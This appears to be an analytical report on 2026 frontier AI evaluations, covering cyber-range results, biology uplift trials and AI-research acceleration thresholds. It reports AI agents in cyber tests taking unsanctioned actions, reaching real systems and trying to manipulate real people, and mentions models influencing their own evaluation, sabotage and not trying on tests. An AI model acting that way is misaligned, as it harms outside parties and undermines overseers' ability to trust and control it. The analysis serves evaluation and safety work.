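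A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Small gains in reliability can make a big difference over a long attack. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to go from 3 completions to 6. With only ten attempts each, chance alone would also produce a gap this large more than a third of the time if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. Results from a second range, Cooling Tower, which concerns industrial equipment, are better evidence of improvement. The later version finished 3 of 10 attempts there, while the earlier version had never completed it.

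For some threats, a success rate of 3 in 10 is already high enough to be dangerous. An attacker who could retry without being detected would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had gained access. Three complete runs are reasonable support for that conclusion, which is about one particular threat.

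The evidence doesn't extend to well-defended networks, because the range had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI repeated these limits in July 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance of an alert that ended the attack. Only 19% of full-length attacks would then escape notice, and a success rate of 6 in 10 would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance per step, the success rate would be about 43%. A model might act more carefully if alerts counted against it, but tests on a range without alerts can't measure how much more carefully.

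AISI built Zero Energy to answer some of these doubts and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth. It is therefore fair to say that both models can solve this network. The lower bounds on their success rates are 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 76% for GPT-6 Astra.

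But all twelve successes were on the same network. They show that the model can repeat an attack, but they are a sample of one for estimating how many hardened networks it could break into. Another network might have no flaws the model can find, however many times it tries.

Zero Energy also had no human defenders, although its machines ran automated protection. Help Net Security reports that AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation. This matters because the models' goal was to steal the stored form of an administrator's password. The misconfigured router gave the models a head start, but they had no login details. AISI intends to test the next version from one position outside the network and one inside.

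AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). They are a floor for the models' skill, but not necessarily for their success rate in real attacks, which a security team could lower. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that it could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, so the test's lack of defenders is little reassurance to a company that has none.

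### Tests that reached real systems

In several cyber tests during 2026, AI agents reached real computer systems, or tried to manipulate real people, outside the test environment. These incidents are strong evidence that agents can sometimes get past the defences of organisations that had not prepared for a test. For a threat that needs only one success, this evidence may be enough to support a positive finding. The complaint that researchers make their targets too easy does not apply to the real systems the agents reached.

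One success in a test is much weaker evidence of reliability, because calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI ran 122 tests with seven models in late July and found 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over 10 runs. That is about 8% of the runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. But this rate covers unsanctioned actions whether or not they worked, and it doesn't measure how many agents were capable of them, since agents that stayed within the rules may also have been able to break them.

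Most of the other incidents became known because an agent broke in. Failed attempts on well-protected systems attract less attention, so a list of incidents will make agents look more reliable than they are. The list would also omit successful intrusions that nobody noticed, so it cannot show how often agents get caught.

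## From test scores to real help for an attacker: biology

In a cyber test, a model can carry out the attack itself, and testers can count how often it succeeds. In biology, a person has to do most of the work. A test score measures what the model knows, but the threshold is about what a beginner could make with its help.

The large developers broadly agree on that threshold. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compared six member companies' frameworks and found slight variations on one idea. A model reaches the threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. The companies call the required uplift "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and have not agreed on numbers for these words. They also describe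 the beginner differently. Anthropic's version at the time assumed a person with funding and up to a year to spend, while Amazon's required the person to succeed "reliably".

The Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide whether to investigate further or add safeguards. Information alone may not give anyone access to a laboratory or dangerous materials.

### Where the chain can break

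Suppose an expert describes a failed experiment in a test question, and a model correctly explains why it failed. To get the same help, a beginner has to notice that something went wrong, describe it in enough detail, and recognise the right answer among any wrong ones. The beginner then has to follow the advice by hand, with the right materials, and keep going if it doesn't work the first time.

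A model can be much less useful to a beginner who cannot spot its errors. On a set of questions about engineering harmless organisms, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average. When Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question, the score rose to 0.81. Anthropic considered the average more realistic, because an attacker could not check which answers were right. A trained biologist could discard some of the bad answers and so get more help from the same model.

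Tacit skill is the part of laboratory work that people learn by watching and doing, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Experts disagree about how much of an obstacle it is. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people tried basic laboratory work with or without a version of Claude. The model made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. That suggests tacit skill may matter less than many experts thought, at least for simple procedures.

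Materials and persistence are harder to study. Trials usually supply the materials or leave them out, though Anthropic argues that cheaper supplies and standard kits have made materials less of an obstacle. Persistence is hard to reproduce because a paid volunteer with a fixed end date has different reasons to continue than an attacker who has a year.

A late step that usually fails limits what better information can achieve. Suppose a beginner has a 30% chance of finding a workable plan, a 50% chance of getting the materials and a 10% chance of doing the laboratory work correctly. If these chances are independent, the beginner succeeds 1.5% of the time. A model that raises the first chance to 90% triples the total to 4.5%, but even raising it to 100% would bring the total only to 5%. To raise the total further, the model has to help with getting the materials or doing the laboratory work.

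### Five kinds of evidence

The table starts with the evidence furthest from the harm and ends with the closest.

| Kind of evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Whether the model can pick out correct statements | The user, and everything that happens after the answer |
| Answers graded by experts | Whether the model's explanations are accurate, detailed and hard to find elsewhere | Whether a beginner would ask the question or understand the answer |
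| Red-teaming against a web baseline | What an expert posing as an attacker can get from the model beyond what the web offers | How a beginner would use the model |
| Planning trials with people | How much better people plan with the model than without it | Work by hand, materials, and mistakes that only show up in practice |
| Laboratory trials with people | Whether people get physical results more often with the model | Obtaining materials, secrecy, and work with dangerous organisms |

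When Google rated Gemini 3 Pro below its threshold, it considered every kind of evidence in the table except planning trials. The model's longer answers were mostly accurate, but they added little to what was already on the web and lacked the detail a poorly resourced attacker would need. Google's red-teamers received a summary of the information available on the web for each stage of an attack and tried to get more from the model, but in biology it mostly saved them time.

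Time savings can matter, because the Forum counts a meaningful reduction in the time a low-skilled attacker needs as one way to reach the threshold. Google judged the savings too small to add expected harm on a severe scale. Its outside testers found that the model could save time for technically trained users, but was of little use to people with less training and sometimes set them back. A red-teamer with a doctorate may therefore overestimate how much the model would help a beginner.

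### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test of laboratory troubleshooting is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), designed by SecureBio. Its questions concern practical laboratory problems and exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed the 279 questions, and 172 of them require an image. The report used the other 107 to test a model called Beam.

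In the version Anthropic used, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Virologists averaged 22.1%, even though the questions were within their own specialities. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists.

The strict scoring exaggerates the gap between the model and the expert. If each question had five independent statements, an expert who judged 74% of them correctly would get full credit on 22% of the questions, and a model with 85% accuracy would get full credit on 44%. The model's score would be twice the expert's, even though its accuracy on each statement was only 11 percentage points higher.

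Anthropic's mark for this test was the experts' average score. Claude Opus 4 exceeded it, but so did the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had rated as sufficiently far below the biology threshold. The test can therefore no longer rule the capability out, and it could never show that a beginner would succeed. Other troubleshooting tests have the same problem. The AI Security Institute found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping with laboratory experiments that go wrong.

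### Trials on paper and on screen

Planning trials test how well people plan with a model's help. In Anthropic's trial of planning for a biological weapon, people with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet, but every participant made at least one critical mistake. A plan can score well on most steps and still fail completely because of a single step, so the average score can more than double without anyone producing a workable plan.

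In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared beginners who could use several models with beginners who had only the internet. Across eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone scored higher than the beginners who used them, so the beginners did not benefit from everything the models knew.

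The AI Security Institute went further and checked written protocols in a real laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. The institute's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. That is evidence that novices can do such work, but without a comparison group it doesn't measure uplift, because some novices succeed without a model.

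By mid-2025, few developers had published even this kind of evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial with human participants for only one, Anthropic.

### A randomised trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest trial of whether models help beginners in a physical laboratory. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant work. They resembled the beginners described in the developers' thresholds quite closely.

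The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

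Three core tasks together modelled the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that cannot replicate on its own. The success rates, as given by Hong and colleagues and in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, were:

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
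|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Core: cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core: DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: virus | 18% | 12% |
| Extension: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row is the main result, which the researchers specified in advance. Four people with models and five without them completed the core tasks. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. But among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on the cell task was significant, at 80% with models and 63% without.

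Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined all the tasks in a statistical analysis after seeing the data. They estimated that using an AI model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI models also got further. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI models had a higher completion rate at 21 of them.

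The participants' records show where the models' help fell short. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but chose the right materials no more often than the other group. Of those with models, 40% never uploaded an image, although most VCT questions include one. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does.

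Google cited preliminary results from this trial when it rated Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, attributing them to Panoplia Laboratories. METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti helped run the trial, identifies Panoplia as Active Site's former name. The participants had used Gemini 2.5, an earlier model, so Google had no laboratory evidence about Gemini 3 Pro itself.

### Why the result neither shows uplift nor excludes it

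If one more person in the model group had finished, the two completion rates would have been nearly equal. The 95% interval for their ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, so the true completion rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 17%.

The researchers had expected many more people to succeed, so they planned the trial to detect a difference between completion rates of 19% and 40%. At the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't rule out a real improvement of that size.

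The combined estimate is more precise, but its interval includes 1, the value at which models make no difference. Hong and colleagues put the probability that models help on a typical task at 85.5%, which leaves about a one-in-seven chance that they have no effect or make things worse.

The trial is better evidence against a large effect. The upper end of the interval, 2.62, is below both marks Anthropic set for its planning trial, 2.8 and 5 times. If those marks are right, mid-2025 models had probably not reached the threshold for an average beginner working for eight weeks. This is only a rough comparison, because succeeding at a laboratory task is not the same as making a weapon, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's marks are right.

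The average may also be the wrong thing to measure. Participants had to complete the cell task before attempting the virus task. If success at the virus and DNA tasks had been independent, the completion rates would have been about 3% with models and 2% without. The actual rates were higher, especially in the internet group, which suggests that the same few capable people succeeded at several tasks. The main result therefore depends on a handful of people who might have finished with or without a model. It is weak evidence of whether a model can turn an ordinary beginner into a capable one, and the results on single steps are more useful for that question.

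The trial may understate the danger. Anthropic's imagined attacker has up to a year, while participants had 156 hours, and a determined attacker might learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. However, more intensive use of the models did not predict success on the cell task. The trial was also easier than a real attack would be, because participants had a laboratory and materials, worked on separate and partly simplified tasks, and had no need to hide. The trial cannot show which of these opposing influences is stronger.

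### One model, several verdicts

Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the laboratory trial and had already gone through Anthropic's other tests, so its results show how much a rating depends on the kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Result | Rating it would suggest on its own |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Above the experts' average | At threshold |
| Four tests of practical biology from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark | At or above human level on three, well below it on reading figures | Approaching |
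| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 17 of 33, with a mark of 27 | Below |
| Planning trial | Scores 2.53 times as high | Cannot rule out |
| Laboratory trial, together with other models | No significant difference in completion | Below, or cannot rule out |

The results are compatible, because a model can know more than a virologist about why an experiment failed and still give a student the wrong list of materials. When results do conflict, the laboratory trial deserves the most weight on whether beginners succeed, because it includes the most steps in the process. But the trial is imprecise, which limits that weight, and a developer should not use an inconclusive trial to dismiss strong results in the other tests.

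Expert judgement can't easily fill the gap. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result. The median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%. The virologists' knowledge of laboratory work evidently did not help them predict how beginners would do, though there were only 17 virologists.

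The same survey offers a rough link between trial results and actual harm. Respondents were asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without. Given that result, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents, rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk. These estimates are judgements, but they suggest that outbreak risk can rise by a much smaller factor than laboratory success.

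### Results that arrive after the models have changed

METR counted four launches of new frontier models during the trial's eight weeks. Participants got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only towards the end. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Google had replaced the Gemini models participants had used.

No comparable laboratory result for beginners with 2026 models had appeared by October 2026. In September, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still cited the trial with mid-2025 models as evidence on laboratory work. It also suggested that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can better judge the answers. In 2026, Anthropic ran a planning trial with biologists who held doctorates. They averaged 0.64 with a model's help and 0.37 without it, although even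 the best plans were not fully workable. Because that trial tested experts, it cannot replace a new one with beginners.

A trial that finds large uplift stays useful as models improve, because a stronger successor would very probably give at least as much. The finding that mid-2025 models did not have a large effect gives much less assurance about a model released a year later. Developers can no longer rely on most of the quick tests either, because models now beat the experts on them. So for a strong new model, "cannot rule out" is often the only rating the evidence supports.

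METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, separately from product launches, and using them to check how informative the quicker tests are. It considers skilled staff harder to find than funding. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it took a team of four more than a year.

A repeat would also need enough participants to detect the effect being tested. METR says a gain of 15 percentage points, for example, would clarify the risk. From a baseline of 6.6%, a trial with about 80 people in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting such a gain. Detecting a mere doubling as reliably would take more than 300 people in each group. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a 2026 repeat to find that only 7% succeeded with models, which no trial of practical size could distinguish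 from the 2025 results.

Even regular trials would leave some models unprotected in the meantime. METR accepts a delay of several months only if a developer can still tighten the safeguards after a worrying result and misuse before then is unlikely. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot tighten the safeguards, because other people already have copies.

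## Thresholds judged by experience instead of tests: AI research

Developers lack recent trials with people in biology, but they have plenty of recent experience in AI research because their own staff use each model to help build the next one. However, they are running out of tests for AI research. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of Anthropic's automated tests in this area, and the company still judged it below the threshold.

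The tests were rule-out tests, made of tasks that would take an expert between about an hour and a week. A researcher's work takes months and includes choosing problems, noticing when a plan has stopped making sense and working with colleagues. A test of month-long work would be slow to run and hard to grade, so developers have relied on the judgment of people who work with the model.

The danger here is indirect. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, models could pass the thresholds for biology and cyberattack before anyone has built the safeguards.

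### Four ways to define the threshold

Google has two levels for AI research, and Anthropic has one threshold that a model can meet in either of two ways.

| Definition | What it requires | When anyone could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, acceleration | The model "has been used to accelerate AI development", and progress is substantially faster than in the past | After the acceleration |
| Google, automation | The model can do all the work of "any team" of Google's capability researchers at roughly comparable cost | Before or after anyone replaces a team |
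| Anthropic, substitution | The models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Before or after anyone replaces them |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Progress is twice as fast, or Anthropic expects it to be, and AI is plausibly a substantial cause | During the acceleration, or before it if the forecast is good |

Google carries out its full assessment before a new model's first external release, when the model has had little time to be used. Under a literal reading of Google's acceleration level, even a model that will later double the pace of research would be below the level at that point. Google can partly correct for this by monitoring models during internal use and after release.

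"Any team" in the automation level is ambiguous. It could mean at least one team, in which case automating the team with the most routine work would be enough, or every team, which is far more demanding.

Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would otherwise expect and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. In July 2026, it clarified that progress can be faster than it would have been without AI and still not meet the threshold. For example, research might become so much harder that people alone would progress at half the old speed, with AI making up the difference. AI would then be responsible for half of all progress, but the overall pace would be unchanged and the threshold would not be met. This makes sense for detecting runaway acceleration, which Anthropic says is its aim, but it is a poor guide to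 how much the company depends on its models. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Which definitions allow an early warning

To rate a model as "approaching" a threshold, developers need something they can measure before the model reaches it. For full automation, they could use the share of a team's work that the model does without help. This measures how close the model is in capability, but not how soon it will reach the threshold, since the last tenth of the work may be the hardest.

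The pace of progress is the obvious measure of acceleration, but it gives a late warning. Suppose models normally gain one point a month on some scale, and comparisons between models can be off by up to four points. If the pace doubles, the extra gain of one point a month takes more than four months to exceed the error. By then the company has made more than eight months' worth of progress at the normal pace. Waiting to see whether the new pace lasts would delay the warning further.

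Anthropic's wording avoids some of this delay because an *expected* doubling is enough, and it can give a useful warning if the company publishes its forecasts. Google's wording, "has been used", excludes forecasts, so any warning has to come from the separate alert threshold below it, which Google can base on expert judgement and other information as well as test scores. Of the three main definitions, full automation allows the clearest measure of distance from the threshold.

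Google also has a good argument for using its own experience as evidence. It does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort than it does into getting models to help with AI research, whereas in biology or cyberattack an outsider might try harder than the company's testers to draw out a capability. If Google's own researchers cannot get a model to speed up their work, that is strong evidence that nobody else can yet.

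For Gemini 3 Pro, Google relied on a test score that was substantially below the alert threshold. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a broader assessment, in which Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end and found that some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. If both findings are right, Argon is below both levels, but they don't show by how much.

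### Claude Opus 4.5: 18 heavy users

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic had previously used automated tests to rule this out, but Opus 4.5 roughly reached the cutoffs. It scored 0.604 on one set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the capability. In another test, it made a piece of code run 252 times as fast, and the cutoff was 100 times. It fell short on a few tasks, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, which would take a person about 40 hours.

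Anthropic therefore also relied on a survey of 18 technical staff, most of them among the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research and estimated how much it increased their productivity. Anthropic also asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher.

None of the 18 participants thought Opus 4.5 had crossed the threshold, although two said, with significant caveats, that it was nearly a complete replacement for an entry-level researcher. The median estimate of the productivity gain was 100%, and the mean was 220%. Participants found the model did well on clearly specified tasks but lacked a colleague's understanding of the overall goal. Most would rather lose access to Opus 4.5 than to Claude Code, which suggests that much of the gain came from the software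 around the model.

Anthropic decided in advance that it would count the survey as ruling the capability out if fewer than half of the participants believed the model could replace a junior researcher and the median productivity estimate was below 3x. Setting a criterion beforehand was good practice, but this one was lax because eight of the 18 participants could have said the model could already do the whole job, and the survey could still have counted as evidence that it couldn't. The actual answers were far from that limit, so this did not affect the result.

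### Claude Opus 4.6: 16 staff and five second thoughts

Three months later, Anthropic no longer used the automated tests to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold. With an experimental scaffold, the model made the code in the speed test run 427 times as fast, more than twice its result with the standard scaffold. Anthropic took this as a sign that better tools might reveal abilities that its ordinary tests had missed.

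The rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. This time Anthropic included people from general research and infrastructure, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It asked respondents whether three months of improvements to the scaffold and tools would more likely than not make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Some of the latter five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as none out of 16.

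The median estimate of the productivity gain was again 100%, with a range from 30% to 700%. Several participants thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job, and some had seen it finish a week's work in less than a day with some guidance. But it lacked taste, had trouble revising its plans and lost track of large codebases.

Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold for Opus 4.6 weaker than for any previous model. It said it was in a "gray zone" and thought it highly probable that models in the near future could cross the threshold. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, in line with what the policy required for a model at the threshold. Opus 4.6 already had the required security. The model was formally below the threshold, but in practice Anthropic treated it much like one for which it could not rule the threshold out.

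Zvi Mowshowitz thought the release was correct, but he argued in *Claude Opus 4.6*, on thezvi, that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

### How much the survey could prove

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed the survey using its questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. The most serious problem was that the lowest probability participants could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 participants had believed there was a 40% chance, Anthropic would have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. A 40% chance is far too high to ignore for a developer that wants to act on small probabilities. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting participants write in any percentage.

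The wording may also have pushed answers downwards. The introduction told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for the rating, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk, so if any of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question, nobody found out. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question as intended. The figure "none out of 16" was therefore inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

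The original answers would have supported the same rating. Only two of 16 respondents thought the model could already replace a junior researcher, and even all five doubtful answers together would have been well below half of the total. Anthropic had not set a cutoff for this survey, but it expected a model at the threshold to receive many positive answers across most areas of its research. It could have reported the original answers as its main result and made the same case without having to defend the follow-ups.

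More broadly, METR was sceptical that people's estimates of AI's effect on their own work are well calibrated, because of its trials with software developers. It was even more sceptical of guesses about what a new model might do with better tools. Averaging more answers would not remove an error that most respondents share.

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this view on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, in the months since release, that anyone had automated an important field of research, rather than on the survey. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The absence of such reports can help confirm a rating, but it comes too late to inform a release decision. Outside tests are also becoming less informative. In June 2026, METR could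 not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on long tasks.

### From Claude Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5

Anthropic replaced its policy less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, and the new threshold no longer refers to an entry-level researcher. It is now met if a model can replace the whole research staff or if AI doubles the pace of progress. The company's doubts about Opus 4.6 therefore concerned a much lower threshold than the one applied to its later models.

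Anthropic revised the new definition in April 2026, the same month it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It has not declared that Mythos Preview or any later model has reached the threshold. METR limited its agreement to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so its conclusion does not cover Mythos Preview.

Several later ratings depended on comparisons with other models. In May, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not go beyond the company's most capable model. In June, it put Claude Sonnet 5 below the threshold because Sonnet 5 did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. If a stronger model cannot replace researchers, a weaker one is unlikely to, so the reasoning is sound on that question. But a mistaken rating for Mythos 5 would carry over to every model compared with it.

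Claude Opus 5 was roughly equal to Mythos 5 in AI research. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was "not close to" substituting for the company's researchers and that AI had caused no dramatic acceleration. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling of the pace.

### How Claude can lead a quarter of the research without doubling its pace

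Five days before releasing Opus 5.5, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. A simple calculation shows that these figures are compatible with the rating, although they appear to conflict with it.

Suppose that the work Claude leads takes up no human time at all, and people do the rest as fast as before. If Claude leads a share s of the work, then

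speed of research = 1 / (1 − s)

With s at 26%, research is 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to lead half of the work.

Doubling the pace of AI *progress* takes more than that, because part of the progress comes from extra computing power. Anthropic's policy gives a hypothetical example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold. That is three years of normal improvement in one year, so AI would have to triple the pace of research on algorithms to double the pace of overall progress.

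The table applies this to the index, with the generous assumption that faster research improves algorithms in proportion.

| Assumption | Speed of research | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26%; people do the rest at their old speed | 1.35 times | 1.18 times |
| Claude leads 26% and makes people 1.5 times as fast at the rest | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| Claude leads 26% and makes people twice as fast at the rest | 2.7 times | 1.85 times |
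| Claude leads two thirds; people do the rest at their old speed | 3 times | 2 times |

The first row is probably too low, because Claude also helps with work that it does not lead. The third is probably too high, because supervising Claude takes time, some of what it does may be work that nobody would otherwise have done, and researchers often have to wait for experiments to run. Staff estimates of their own productivity are not a reliable way to choose between the rows. The mean gain of 220% from the Opus 4.5 survey would by itself imply a doubling of overall progress, and nobody at Anthropic concluded that this had happened.

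Claude reached 26% only in August, and most of the research behind a model released in September must have been done before then. If the share rose steadily, it averaged about 13% over the preceding six months.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for the index, and a model may misjudge how much another model contributed. If the same model applied the same rule in both months, February's total of under 1% limits how often it wrongly credits Claude. But August probably had much more shared work, where it is harder to tell who led. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's answers. It had already warned, when evaluating Opus 4.6, that using a model to help evaluate itself could give a misaligned model a chance to influence the result.

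Even so, the index is the best candidate for a warning mark. At the average rate since February, about four points a month, Claude would lead two thirds of the work in roughly ten months. A mark that gives six months' notice would then be about 42%. These figures depend on the simple model above, and the share could rise faster or level off. They suggest that Anthropic's models may reach the threshold soon, even though their capabilities are still some way below it.

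The same calculation supports one of METR's criticisms, that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. A developer that watches only for full automation could miss the acceleration it is worried about. Anthropic's second criterion and Google's acceleration level both cover this case.

### OpenAI's thresholds and Astra

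A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if its impact, compared with 2024, equals giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, which OpenAI recognises by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a research agent better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks, with that pace lasting several months. This is a much greater acceleration than Anthropic's doubling.

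High works as an early warning here because OpenAI uses it to mark when self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. It requires only security controls, not the halt to development that Critical requires.

OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's high ratings covered only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so its rating in self-improvement was presumably below High. There is some reason to doubt that rating. An assistant as good as the researcher would at most double the researcher's output, and Anthropic's staff had reported a median gain of that size from Opus 4.5 ten months earlier. But those were self-reports from another company, and Astra's effect on OpenAI's research could be smaller.

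Whether Astra was High in this domain made little practical difference, because its biology rating already required the same standard of security. The main loss from a mistaken rating would be the warning, without which OpenAI would have less reason to prepare for Critical.

### Staff as judges of their employer's product

People who work for a company have reasons to misjudge its models in either direction. They may be proud of a model and overrate it, and the company benefits if customers and investors believe that the model speeds up research. But a rating at the threshold creates duties. Under Anthropic's current policy, it makes outside review compulsory for risk reports with significant redactions. If Anthropic also has a clear lead over its competitors, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. A company can therefore gain both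 from impressive figures about its models' contribution and from a rating below the threshold. This is a reason to want evidence for both claims, though it doesn't show that either is false.

There is a strong case for asking staff, because only they know what their work involves, how much of it a model did and how fast unreleased models are improving. This is the usual defence of relying on their judgement, but it is a much weaker argument for letting the company alone interpret their answers. METR had only part of the data on Opus 4.6, yet it found a misreported answer and a question that could not distinguish a 1% risk from a 49% risk.

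Most of the remedies are simple. A company can have an outside body run the survey anonymously, ask for percentages, and set the cutoff before anyone answers. It can question a random sample of respondents afterwards, including those who gave reassuring answers. METR also recommends tracking the efficiency of algorithms over time and spending on inputs to AI research. These figures don't depend on how anyone feels about the model, and an outside reviewer could check them without having worked at the company.

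## When a test understates or overstates a model

A test can understate or overstate a model's ability even when the tasks are relevant and the grading is accurate. A model scores too low if the testers fail to draw out its full ability or if it doesn't try. It scores too high if it finds a way around the task or has already seen the answers. Either error can lead to the wrong rating.

### Scores that are too low

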